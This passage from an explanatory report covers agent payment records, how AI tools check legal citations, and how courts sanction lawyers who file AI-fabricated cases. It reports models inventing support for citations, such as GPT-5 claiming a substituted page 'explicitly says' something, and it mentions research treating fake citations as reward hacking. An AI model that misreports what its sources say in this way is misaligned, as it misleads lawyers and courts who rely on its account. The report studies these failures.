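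Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, already produces some of these records. It can show the limits a user approved and what each participant saw, but it does not determine who bears a loss. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require evidence linking the user's instruction to the final outcome across companies.

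Better records would not help every user. A signed record in the keyboard case would have shown that Robb chose "Allow Always", which Meta had already concluded without one. Luitel's scheme depends on the user reading the translated limits before approving them, and people who approve prompts by habit could approve these too. The scheme also requires retailers to refuse orders they would otherwise be paid for, so retailers may want something in return, such as protection from disputed charges.

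*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note published by the International Monetary Fund, makes a related proposal. A model would search, compare and negotiate, fixed rules in a separate layer would authorise payments, and a third layer would move the money. A language model can respond differently to the same request, while a rule such as "no transfer above $500" gives the same result every time. This design would have helped in the case of Lobstar Wilde, but less in Robb's, because the fixed rule he had set allowed the messages.

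### Business payments

There are hardly any well-documented public cases of a company's agent paying the wrong invoice or issuing an unjustified refund without being manipulated by an outsider. One reason may be that few companies yet let agents make payments without human approval. Davidovic and Tourpe described adoption in April 2026 as early and limited, with people typically still reviewing and finalising purchases. Companies can also correct an overpayment privately with a supplier they know, and have little reason to publicise it.

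Davidovic and Tourpe describe a warehouse agent that detects a delivery, retrieves the invoice and starts the payment. If it retrieves the wrong invoice, the amount may still look plausible and the supplier may be genuine. Accounting departments have long guarded against this error by comparing the invoice with the order and the delivery record before paying. Software can make the same comparison with fixed rules and send any mismatch to an employee.

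A business that skips this check has less legal protection than a consumer. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers only personal accounts, and wire transfers between businesses fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted. If a bank follows an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith, the business is generally bound even by a payment order it never authorised. The business can avoid this by proving that the order did not come from someone it had entrusted with payments, or from someone who got access through a source it controlled. This would be hard to prove if an agent had used the company's own login.

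## Checking citations by hand and by machine

Checking citations is like matching invoices to orders, except that the reviewer has to compare each citation with a court decision and read at least part of the decision.

### The steps of a cite-check

A reviewer goes through each citation in this order:

1. Look up the reference, such as 15 F.3d 1338, and confirm that a decision starts there.
2. Compare the names. That reference belongs to Cinel v. Connick, so a brief that attaches it to Boone v. Vinson is wrong even if both cases are real.
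3. Find any quoted words on the page the brief cites and compare them word for word.
4. Read enough of the decision to see whether it supports the point, and whether the passage comes from the court's opinion or from a judge who disagreed.
5. Find out whether the decision is still good law. A higher court may have reversed it, or a new statute may have replaced the rule.

Taranukhin and Shwartz add that the cited authority must apply to the dispute. For example, a real decision may support the point but come from a court whose rulings do not bind the court hearing the case.

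The first two steps are free if CourtListener has the case, but it has gaps. Liu and colleagues collected 27,949 different citations from federal appeals briefs and found no match there for 2,854 of them, about 10%. Most of those were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. A failed search on a free website is a reason to look further, not proof that a case is invented. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of citations by language models, likewise records a legal citation missing from CourtListener as unverifiable instead of fabricated.

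Quotations and holdings are also free to check when the full text is online, but checking page numbers often requires Westlaw or Lexis. The last step, checking whether a case is still good law, is the hardest without a subscription because CourtListener does not show this. Lawyers use Shepard's on Lexis or KeyCite on Westlaw, which track how later decisions have cited a case. Commercial services can charge up to $100 per search. Canada has a free database, CanLII, with nearly all judgments since 2001, so an Ontario tribunal could fairly expect litigants to confirm a case with "a simple search on CanLII".

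A reviewer short of time may check only a sample. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) argues, using a statistical model, that a clean sample is especially weak evidence when errors are rare. Suppose a brief has 60 citations, two of them fake, and the reviewer checks ten at random. The chance of missing both fakes is (50 × 49) / (60 × 59), or about 69%.

### A benchmark built from planted errors

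Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, LePhantomCite, to measure how well AI models check citations. It has 1,300 excerpts with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are false. The researchers took 1,000 of the excerpts from 245 federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are statements of a case's holding that language models wrote for an older study. The researchers checked these on Westlaw and found that 42 were correct.

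| Type of error | How it got into the benchmark | Number | GPT-5's recall with search tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | Invented series of law reports with random numbers | 158 | 100% |
| Mismatched case name | Name or reference of another real case | 189 | 100% |
| Wrong page reference | An earlier page of the same decision | 177 | 52.8% |
| Misquotation | One or two words replaced with synonyms | 167 | 95.2% |
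| Misrepresented holding | Altered holding, or a false one from the older study | 416 | 83.2% |

Recall is the share of the false items that a model flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A model that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, so researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, which is low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

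The researchers tested five models on 390 of the excerpts. Each model checked them once without tools and once as an agent that could search CourtListener and the web and read decisions, in up to 30 steps per excerpt.

| Model (without → with search tools) | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% → 84.4% | 36.9% → 40.8% | 45.2% → 55.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.5% → 65.0% | 45.9% → 28.9% | 37.4% → 40.0% |
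| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.5% → 66.9% | 25.3% → 16.9% | 32.0% → 27.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.7% → 55.1% | 14.9% → 21.1% | 20.0% → 30.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% → 41.1% | 14.6% → 12.0% | 20.7% → 18.6% |

Search tools helped every model find more errors, but three of the five also became less precise. One reason is that weaker models often treated the lack of a match in CourtListener as proof that a citation was invented. Of the 132 genuine citations in the test that CourtListener could not match, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% and GPT-5 flagged 25%.

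GPT-5's perfect score on non-existent citations probably overstates how well it would catch citations invented by a chatbot. The planted fakes cited law reports that do not exist, such as a fourth series of the California Reporter, while a chatbot usually invents a case in a real series. A checker can reject a non-existent series at once, but a plausible citation that is missing from a free database could be fake or just not included there.

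GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, and half of the excerpts contained two citations or fewer. It reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of excerpts, partly because it often repeated searches that had already failed. A full brief with 100 citations would take hundreds of steps. But the checks found real mistakes, including more than ten typos lawyers had made in the original briefs.

### Why most warnings are false alarms

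The researchers report a precision of 40.8% for GPT-5, so about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. Calculating precision from GPT-5's recall (0.844) and F1 score (0.550) gives the same figure: F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) = 40.8%. This formula works only if the researchers pooled the results from all excerpts instead of averaging a separate score for each, and the match is consistent with pooling.

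The proportion would be worse in ordinary use, because about a quarter of the benchmark's citations are false. Out of 100 such citations, GPT-5 would catch about 21 of the 25 false ones and raise about 30 false alarms over the 75 genuine ones. That is 40 false alarms per 100 genuine citations. If this rate stays the same, a brief with fewer errors produces more false alarms and fewer correct warnings:

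| False citations per 100 | Correct warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 21 | 30 | 41% |
| 5 | 4 | 38 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |

These estimates are rough because a single genuine citation can draw several warnings, such as one about its page and another about its quotation. But a reader who has followed up 30 false alarms may well dismiss the next warning, even if it is correct.

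Liu and colleagues also tested Claude Code with a newer model, Opus 4.8. Its precision was 76.1%, its recall was 62.8%, and its F1 score was 68.8%, the best in the study. By the same calculation, in a brief with 100 citations, five of them false, it would raise about six false alarms but catch only three of the five. It caught just 3.6% of wrong page references. The paper prints an implausible margin of error beside that figure, but Claude's overall recall fits a rate about that low. A court clerk who screens many filings might prefer Claude's shorter list of flagged citations, while a lawyer who will read every case anyway loses little from GPT-5's false alarms.

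### Newer models still accept the wrong page

In *Is this Citation on Point?* (August 2026), Verma tested 14 model configurations, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Verma gave each model a passage from a court opinion or brief, along with the text of the cited authority, and asked whether the authority supported the passage. When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models detected the change 93% to 100% of the time. When Verma changed only the page within the same case, they detected 37% to 61% of the changes in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

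Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results on page references to missing page numbers in free databases. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Verma's models were given the text of the page. In one test, the correct page discussed how courts should read statements in context, and the substituted page described competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something about context. It produced similar invented reasons for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted. A lawyer who reads only the model's explanation would find it convincing.

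Some substituted pages may support the point by chance, so the models may have done slightly better than these figures suggest. When stricter instructions told them to look for the quoted words on the page, every model caught more wrong pages but also rejected more genuine citations. For GPT-4.1 on court opinions, the share of wrong pages caught rose from 38% to 66%, and the share of genuine citations rejected rose from 11% to 23%.

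Results are better when a model has the whole decision and a single claim to check. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models 3,396 short claims about decisions by New York's highest court. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, classified 97% correctly, but the researchers had used it to help build the test, which may have favoured it. On average, the models accepted 4.3% of the claims that a decision contradicted and 15.4% of those it did not address. Some of the latter mistakes are debatable. For example, several models accepted a claim that a case involved "leaving the scene" of an accident, though the decision gave only the statute's number. A human reviewer who knew the statute might also have accepted the claim.

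Using two different models can reduce errors. In the test where models picked a case's holding from a list, Demir found that Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of items. Demir then accepted its answer only when it matched the choice of pplx-decider, a model that gives each option a probability instead of writing text. Wrong choices fell to 9.4%, but the share of items sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

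### When a search finds a fake case

A search of Westlaw or Lexis can turn up an invented case, because judges name such cases in the rulings that expose them. Both databases now show the fake Varghese opinion only as an image inside the *Mata* ruling. According to UNC Law Library, both place a warning at the top of any ruling they know to contain citations suspected of being invented. Westlaw's warning includes the words "unverified citations, likely generated by AI tools", and Lexis was introducing a pink triangle with a red exclamation mark. By 5 June 2026, Lexis had marked 889 rulings and Westlaw 797.

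Both databases are supposed to leave invented citations unlinked, but both have occasionally linked one to the real case at the same reference. Westlaw's warning can also take a day or two to appear. It describes the citations as "not attributable to the Court", which would be wrong if the judge had relied on them in an order, as happened in Shahid's divorce case.

A search for the full name of *Varghese* should return *Mata* and a 2026 Fifth Circuit ruling that mentions the fake case. A hurried reviewer could take two federal results as proof that the case exists without opening either and seeing the warning. The safe test is to open the cited decision itself, because finding only documents that mention a case does not verify it.

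AI checkers can make the same mistake. In an example from Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 could not find Walters v. Benedict College on CourtListener, so it searched the web. When it found a court document that cited the case, it marked the citation as correct. Walters was a real case, but the same method could have approved the fabricated Varghese.

### Who does the work when the filer does not

The person filing a brief can check its citations with the least effort, because they know which ones came from a chatbot and can delete any they doubt. The opposing lawyer has to treat every citation as suspect, and the judge's clerk may then repeat the work. In the Chicago lead-paint case, the plaintiffs' lawyer spent 59.5 hours exposing the errors.

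A side that does not check its opponent's citations may also lose any claim to compensation. In Noland v. Land of the Free, a California appeals court sanctioned a lawyer in 2025 over fabricated citations but refused to make him pay the other side. The opposing lawyers had not alerted the court and seemed to have learned of the fakes only from its order to show cause. Verma suggests that lawyers may come to have a duty to check their opponents' citations as well as their own. Such a duty would catch more fakes, but it would also make the careful side pay for checks the other side should have done.

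People without lawyers have the most trouble checking either side's citations. They accounted for about 60% of the US cases in Charlotin's database by June 2026, according to UNC Law Library. Liu and colleagues warn that if safe use of AI requires a commercial database, hiring a lawyer could be cheaper than using a chatbot. They recommend free access to all case law, which would also help automated checkers.

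### Whether AI still saves time after checking

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a "verification-value paradox" in which a lawyer who does not know where a tool tends to fail must check everything or accept the risk. The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 lets a lawyer check less when earlier tests give a reasonable basis for relying on the tool. But a tool that does well on one task may fail on another, and companies can change a model without changing its name.

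There is some evidence that AI saves time. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Schwarcz and Choi, which found that language models helped law students draft documents faster. The paper also cites interviews in which 85% of public defenders doubted that AI could reliably verify research. The drafting result doesn't show that lawyers would finish a checked brief sooner, and the interviews collected opinions rather than working times. To settle the question, researchers would have to time lawyers from the start of an assignment to a fully checked filing, with and without AI.

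Whether an AI draft saves time also depends on how the lawyer would otherwise have worked. A lawyer who does the research by hand reads the cases before citing them, so the final check is short. With an AI draft, the reading comes at the end. If a chatbot saves six hours of research and writing, and the draft has 30 citations that take ten minutes each to check, the lawyer saves only one hour overall. With 40 citations, the lawyer would lose time. These numbers are illustrative, but newer models do tend to put more citations in each document, which adds to the checking.

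*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers check AI-generated briefs because the penalties for not checking outweigh the burden of checking. Feldman and the other sanctioned lawyers did not do this, though court records cannot show how many other lawyers did. A lawyer can shorten the check by first cutting every citation the argument does not need.

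## Sanctions, court rules and whether they deter

Courts have responded to false citations with everything from a warning to dismissal of a lawsuit. Most penalties are much milder than the severe ones that attract press coverage.

### From a warning to losing the case

Charlotin's database records the outcome of each case. Ten days in January 2026 supply an example of every common penalty:

| Penalty | Example |
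|---|---|
| Warning | A federal judge in Texas warned a lawyer in Yue v. Reaction Labs (20 January). |
| Training | Georgia's Court of Appeals ordered a lawyer in Tolbert v. State to take legal education classes, among other penalties (22 January). |
| Fine | A federal judge in California fined a self-represented litigant $500 in Hang Zhang v. Driscoll (14 January). |
| Costs or fees | A federal judge in Florida ordered a lawyer in Hodges v. Meridian Waste to pay $7,000 in costs and speak to bar associations or law students about the experience (16 January). |
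| Removal from the case | A federal court in Arizona revoked an out-of-state lawyer's permission to appear in Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security (13 January). |
| Referral to the regulator | A federal judge in Massachusetts reported a lawyer in Kaufman v. Upton to the bar (21 January). |
| Loss of the case | A Tel Aviv court dismissed the claim in Gonen v. Ashkenazi (22 January). |

A fine punishes the filer, while an award of costs or fees also reimburses the opponent for exposing the error. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, possibly a record. Dismissal, or a default judgment like the one in *Flycatcher*, mainly hurts the client.

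Such sums are unusual. Only five of 50 decisions in the database from 9 to 23 January 2026 required anyone to pay a fine or costs, and 21 ended in a warning. Nine had no recorded outcome and four were orders to show cause, so a few more penalties may have followed.

### What a judge must find first

When an opponent asks for sanctions under Rule 11, the test is objective, so a lawyer who made no reasonable inquiry has broken the rule even if they believed the citations were real. A judge who acts without such a request does not have to give the lawyer the usual 21 days to withdraw the filing, so some appeals courts require worse conduct than carelessness in those cases.

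The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, requires conduct "akin to contempt" before a lawyer can be sanctioned. In *Mata*, Judge Castel in New York applied a test that is harder to meet. He required subjective bad faith, which depends on what the lawyers knew or suspected. A lawyer who trusted a chatbot out of ignorance could therefore be sanctioned in one part of the country but not in another.

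Judges can also punish misconduct under their inherent power, which is a court's authority to control its own proceedings without relying on a written rule. They can use it against conduct that Rule 11 does not cover, but only if they find bad faith or something equivalent.

### Johnson v. Dunn: a judge rejects fines

Judge Anna Manasco had to use her inherent power to impose sanctions in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, was suing Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prison system. In May 2025, Dunn's lawyers at Butler Snow, a large firm, filed one motion to question Johnson under oath and another to make him hand over information. Together, the motions contained five false citations.

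Matthew Reeves, a partner, asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and added them to drafts of two motions by his colleague William Cranford. Cranford checked the additions for grammar and typos, then signed and filed both motions. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, skimmed one motion and did not read the other, though his name was on both. There was little reason to take the risk, because both sides already agreed that Dunn's lawyers could question Johnson and disagreed only about when.

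Johnson's lawyers reported the citations. Manasco searched for the cases herself, could not find them, and ordered the lawyers who had cited them to explain. Three hours later, Lunsford asked to be excused from the hearing. At the hearing, he admitted that he had not yet looked into how far the problem went.

Rule 11 does not apply to motions about discovery, when the parties exchange evidence. Separate discovery rules are supposed to cover those motions, but Judge Manasco found nothing in them about false statements of law. Alabama's professional rule on honesty to courts forbids only knowing falsehoods, and none of the three lawyers knew the cases were fake. That left only her inherent power to sanction the lawyers, so she had to decide whether each had acted in bad faith.

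Manasco found that the three lawyers' conduct met the bad-faith standard. Reeves had ignored repeated warnings from courts and his own firm. Cranford and Lunsford did not know that Reeves had used ChatGPT, but they had made no effort to check what they were filing. Manasco treated that indifference as equivalent to bad faith, which made the standard much easier to meet than its name suggests.

The lawyers' firm pointed out that real cases supported the same legal points. Manasco called this luck and gave them no credit for it. She reasoned that a lighter penalty would tempt lawyers to skip the check whenever they felt sure of the law. She also refused to count their embarrassment in the press as part of the punishment.

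Manasco reviewed earlier cases in which judges had mostly imposed fines of $500 to $5,000. If those fines worked, she wrote, "there would not be so many cases to cite". She also thought they failed to reflect how serious it is to present invented law to a court. She wanted a penalty that would make unchecked AI use unprofitable.

On 23 July 2025 the judge publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. They also had to send her order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases, and to every lawyer at their firm. For a partner at a large firm, telling every client is probably worse than paying a $5,000 fine.

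The judge did not sanction the law firm, Butler Snow, which had warned its lawyers about AI in June 2023 and required written permission to use it for research. After the errors came to light, Butler Snow paid another firm, Morgan Lewis, to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings, and Morgan Lewis found no more fabricated cases. Because Rule 11 normally holds firms jointly responsible, Butler Snow might have been punished if the same citations had appeared in a different kind of motion.

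Removing the lawyers from the case did little harm to Dunn, because the state attorney general's office had other lawyers who could represent him. A client with less money might struggle to find a replacement. The attorney general's office was willing to keep Lunsford even after learning about the citations, which supports Manasco's view that courts cannot rely on clients to punish their lawyers.

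### Ayinde: the powers of English courts

Seven weeks earlier, in *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court in London had similarly held that professional guidance alone was not enough, noting that lawyers had received plenty of warnings about AI. It required heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms to take practical steps to ensure that their lawyers follow the rules. In future cases, judges will ask whether they have.

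The court also described its powers over lawyers who submit false material:

- It can criticise a lawyer publicly, though this will rarely be enough by itself.
- It can make a lawyer pay costs that their improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct caused, under what English law calls a wasted costs order.
- It can strike out a case.
- It can refer the lawyer to a regulator, which it considers likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer cites fake cases.
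- It can start proceedings for contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison. Negligence is not enough for contempt, because the lawyer must know the material is false or lack an honest belief that it is true.
- It can refer the matter to the police if a lawyer may have deliberately tried to pervert the course of justice. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

At an earlier hearing, another judge had ordered the barrister in *Ayinde* and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. She denied knowingly using AI. The High Court saw two likely explanations for her five fake cases. Either she had included them deliberately, or she had used AI and lied about it in a witness statement. It held that either would be contempt.

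The barrister had suggested a third possibility, that she relied on AI summaries in internet search results without realising what they were. That would have been careless but not necessarily dishonest. The court received no evidence that the fake cases had come from such summaries.

The court found that the threshold for contempt was met but did not start proceedings. The barrister was very junior and had already been reported to her regulator, and a case against her alone could not resolve the questions about her training and supervision. The court made its own referral and warned that its leniency was not a precedent. It also referred the solicitor in charge of the law centre, because he had responded inadequately when the council told him the cases did not exist.

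The court heard a second case at the same time. In a claim for £89.4 million against Qatar National Bank and another company, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One fake decision was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, who was deciding the application in which it was cited. The High Court accepted that the solicitor had not known the citations were fake, but still referred him to his regulator.

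*Ayinde* and *Johnson* both treat a false citation as serious even when the legal point is correct. In *Ayinde*, the barrister's lawyers compared her mistake to mislabelling a tin that had the right contents. The High Court rejected the comparison. A judge needs to read the authority to decide whether the legal point is correct, and cannot read a case that does not exist.

### New rules and their status

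Some courts and professional bodies have responded with new rules, although existing ones already require lawyers to check their work.

| Source | Requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| American Bar Association, Opinion 512 | Lawyers should check AI output as thoroughly as the tool and task require. | Advice issued in July 2024, not binding by itself |
| Florida Supreme Court | Signers represent that the authorities exist and are accurately cited. | Adopted in May 2026 |
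| California courts | Courts must have policies on generative AI that address hallucinations. | Required |
| State Bar of California | Lawyers would have to verify that authorities exist and are accurate. | Proposed as of October 2026 |
| Texas | Signers would represent that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. | Proposed as of October 2026 |
| Judge Nancy Rosenstengel, Illinois | Nobody may use AI to present arguments or during trials. | In effect in her courtroom only, under an order of 30 November 2026 |

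The information on California and Texas comes from Demir. The Texas proposal is more specific than Florida's rule because it also mentions quotations and holdings. A lawyer who cites a real case for something it never decided might argue that the citation is "accurate", but would have difficulty arguing that the holding is.

If Manasco's reading in *Johnson* is right, adding similar wording to the federal Rule 11 would not cover discovery motions like the ones before her. The federal advisory committee would also have to change the discovery rules or remove Rule 11's exception for discovery. *Johnson* partly supports the argument in the committee's agenda materials that courts already have enough tools, since Manasco did find a way to punish the lawyers. But to do so, she had to establish something equivalent to bad faith.

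Rosenstengel's ban concerns speech rather than filings. During a hearing in an employment case, the lawyer Tom Applewhite typed on his phone before answering almost every question she asked. He told her he was using a closed AI system that drew on ten years of case records, and he seemed to keep using it after she raised the subject, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawyer Used AI to Answer Nearly Every Question From a Judge*. She saw no sign that he was considering whether the answers were accurate or helped his client.

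She found no invented citations in his written submissions and did not sanction him. But even a careful lawyer who reads out an answer seconds after receiving it has no time to check its citations. The ban also covers people without lawyers, who may need more help during a hearing.

In a footnote at the end of the order, the court asks AI agents to remind users that courts generally disapprove of using AI for oral argument. The footnote can affect only agents that read the order, and those agents may still not pass on the reminder.

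Requirements elsewhere vary widely. The R Street Institute, a think tank, counts 38 states where courts or bar associations have issued AI policies, rules or guidance. The federal court for northern Texas requires lawyers to disclose AI use on the first page of a filing, while New York's state courts discourage such requirements. Disclosure helps a judge identify filings that may need closer attention, but it does not show whether anyone checked them. A rule requiring accurate citations applies equally to human mistakes and can be enforced without proving that AI was involved.

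### What the case counts measure

Charlotin's database is the main source for claims that the problem is growing. It contained about 712 decisions on 29 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). OPB reports that the total had passed 1,200 by early April 2026, with about 800 from US courts. It reached 1,545 on 4 June, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), and 2,203 by October.

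These totals count published decisions, not fake citations. To be included, a decision must discuss the use of AI in more than a passing reference. Charlotin also requires the court to have found or implied reliance on hallucinated material, though he makes exceptions for some cases in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He describes this as a judgment call.

He also adds older decisions as he learns of them. The database had about 712 entries at the end of 2025. In October it listed 2,203 matters, of which 1,264 were from 2026 and 939 were from earlier years. About 227 of those earlier decisions, nearly a quarter, must therefore have been added after 2025.

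The late additions change the apparent growth rate. About 90% of the December entries were from 2025, an average of roughly 53 a month. The 2026 decisions average about 140 a month over nine months, or 2.6 times as many. If all 227 late additions were from 2025, that year's average rises to 72 a month, and the 2026 average is just under twice that. The 2026 figure will probably grow too as Charlotin finds more cases from this year.

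Case totals can differ greatly between databases with different criteria. One Australian database lists 295 cases from Australia, while Charlotin's had 74 in June 2026. Comparing countries or years therefore requires using the same database and checking when each total was taken.

### How courts treat people without lawyers

Self-represented litigants account for more than half of the US cases, and judges usually treat them leniently. They were involved in 28 of the 50 January decisions, of which 16 ended with only a warning, two in fines and one in an order to pay costs. Only five of the 22 decisions involving lawyers ended in a warning, and one of those lawyers also had to hire local counsel.

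Rule 11 applies to self-represented litigants too, but it requires only an inquiry that is reasonable under the circumstances, and someone with no legal training may not know how to look up a case. In a British tax appeal in 2023, a woman named Harber cited nine invented tribunal decisions. She said they came from a friend in a solicitor's office, and she had not known that real decisions were available on free websites. Judges also cannot report self-represented litigants to a professional regulator, and may be unable to collect a large fine from them.

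Some litigants have few alternatives to AI. Zhong, a software engineering manager, contacted about 80 lawyers and legal organisations about alleged discrimination against Asian American applicants before he and his son drafted complaints with AI, according to Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. Judge Michael Scudder, of the federal Seventh Circuit appeals court, has written that AI offers "great promise" for people who cannot afford a lawyer, The Decoder reports. Harsh penalties for every mistake could discourage people with valid claims.

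But courts are not always lenient with people who represent themselves. In 2024 a Missouri appeals court dismissed one such litigant's appeal over multiple fake citations. In England, a former solicitor named Bandla represented himself in an appeal against being struck off and cited 25 cases that did not exist. He argued that his points were still sound. In May 2025 the judge struck out his grounds of appeal, noting that he had never withdrawn the citations, even after his opponent pointed them out.

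### Whether sanctions deter

Manasco inferred from the number of cases that fines do not deter, but that number can grow even if sanctions make each lawyer more careful. For the same reason, her conclusion does not follow from Charlotin's figures. He told OPB that he had recently received ten cases from ten different courts on a single day, while penalties were also rising.

Suppose lawyers prepare 10,000 briefs with AI in one year and courts find fake cases in 2% of them, or 200 briefs. If sanctions then halve the rate to 1% but lawyers prepare three times as many briefs with AI, courts will find fake cases in 300. The total would rise by half even though the sanctions reduced the share of briefs with fake cases.

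#### AI use is rising too

AI use in court filings has clearly grown, though nobody knows exactly how much. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints (the documents that start lawsuits) they examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. Law360's *Stanford Estimates Ballooning Use Of AI In Okla., Calif. Courts* gives the estimate as 72% for complaints by self-represented litigants and 34% for those by lawyers. The study left out debt-collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*.

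The researchers also showed that such estimates can be unreliable, as one detector labelled anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints as AI-written, depending on its settings. AI had almost certainly been used in the filings in Charlotin's database, so the researchers calibrated their detectors by comparing those filings with other documents. They then estimated how many complaints were more similar to the filings with hallucinations than to filings from before ChatGPT.

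This should make the estimates more reliable, and Stanford HAI describes them as conservative. But filings that got someone into trouble may not be typical of AI-assisted writing. A lawyer who carefully edits a chatbot's draft may leave few traces of AI text, so the method could miss the users who are least likely to cite fake cases.

In a separate study of federal courts, Anand Shah and Joshua Levy ran 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026, through an AI detector. The share flagged as containing AI-generated text rose from almost zero to more than 18%, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Apparent Surge in Self-Represented Litigation Using AI* (2026). With only 200 complaints a year, the 18% figure has a sampling margin of error of about five percentage points.

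Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises the original paper's choice of AI detector, Pangram, because the accuracy test that paper cited did not include legal text. The response also notes that AI detectors disproportionately flag writing by people whose first language is not English, which could inflate the estimates of AI use by self-represented litigants in particular.

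People without lawyers, excluding prisoners, filed an average of about 23,000 new federal lawsuits a year from 2005 to 2022, and 41,490 in 2025, Law360 reports. The increase is largest in simpler kinds of cases, such as consumer credit disputes, where a chatbot can more easily produce the paperwork. Causes other than chatbots may have contributed, but more people filing without lawyers means more chances for a fake citation, even if each person is as careful as before.

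#### The missing rate

To find out whether sanctions deter, researchers need to know what share of AI-assisted filings contain fake citations and how that share changes over time. Charlotin's database gives an incomplete count of filings with fake citations. The Stanford and federal studies estimate AI use in complaints, which usually cite fewer cases than briefs. Dividing the database's count by those estimates would therefore not give a meaningful rate.

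Recorded decisions nearly doubled between 2025 and 2026, after allowing for late additions. If the number of AI-assisted briefs also doubled, courts caught fake citations at about the same rate per brief, but if it tripled, that rate fell by about a third. Even knowing the number of briefs would not settle whether sanctions deter fake citations, because opponents and judges now know what to look for and probably catch a larger share of them.

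A better study would check every citation in a random sample of briefs, including ones nobody has complained about. It would separate lawyers from self-represented litigants, because most self-represented litigants receive only warnings and their mistakes are weak evidence of whether fining lawyers works. Researchers could study the Tenth Circuit's new certification by comparing briefs filed there before and after 1 January 2027 with briefs from appeals courts that did not change their rules. This would test the effect of a new rule, not of larger fines, but the same method would work for a court that announced tougher penalties.

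#### Who a penalty can influence

Achieving Manasco's goal of making unchecked AI use unprofitable depends on both the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty. Suppose checking a brief takes five hours and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, so skipping the check saves $1,500. A $5,000 fine outweighs that saving only if the chance of receiving it exceeds 30%. At a 5% chance, the penalty would have to exceed $30,000. Most fines are much smaller, though damage to a lawyer's reputation adds to the penalty.

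That calculation assumes a lawyer who knows the citations may be fake and decides to take the risk. Cranford and Lunsford did not know that their motions contained AI output, so they would not have thought about the penalty for using AI unchecked, even if the fine had been larger. Feldman and Lindsay submitted more false citations after judges had challenged earlier ones, which suggests that the threat of a penalty does not reliably deter even people who have been caught.

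Sanctions may have more effect on organisations. After the errors in *Johnson*, Butler Snow promised to review every authority before filing, and the law centre in *Ayinde* told its staff to check all citations from barristers. A firm can assign someone to do the check and refuse to file until it is done, rather than rely on each lawyer to remember the risk. Manasco's decision not to sanction Butler Snow gives other firms a reason to adopt policies and investigate mistakes. But Reeves broke a policy that Butler Snow already had, so a court that wants to encourage effective checks should also ask whether anyone made sure they happened.
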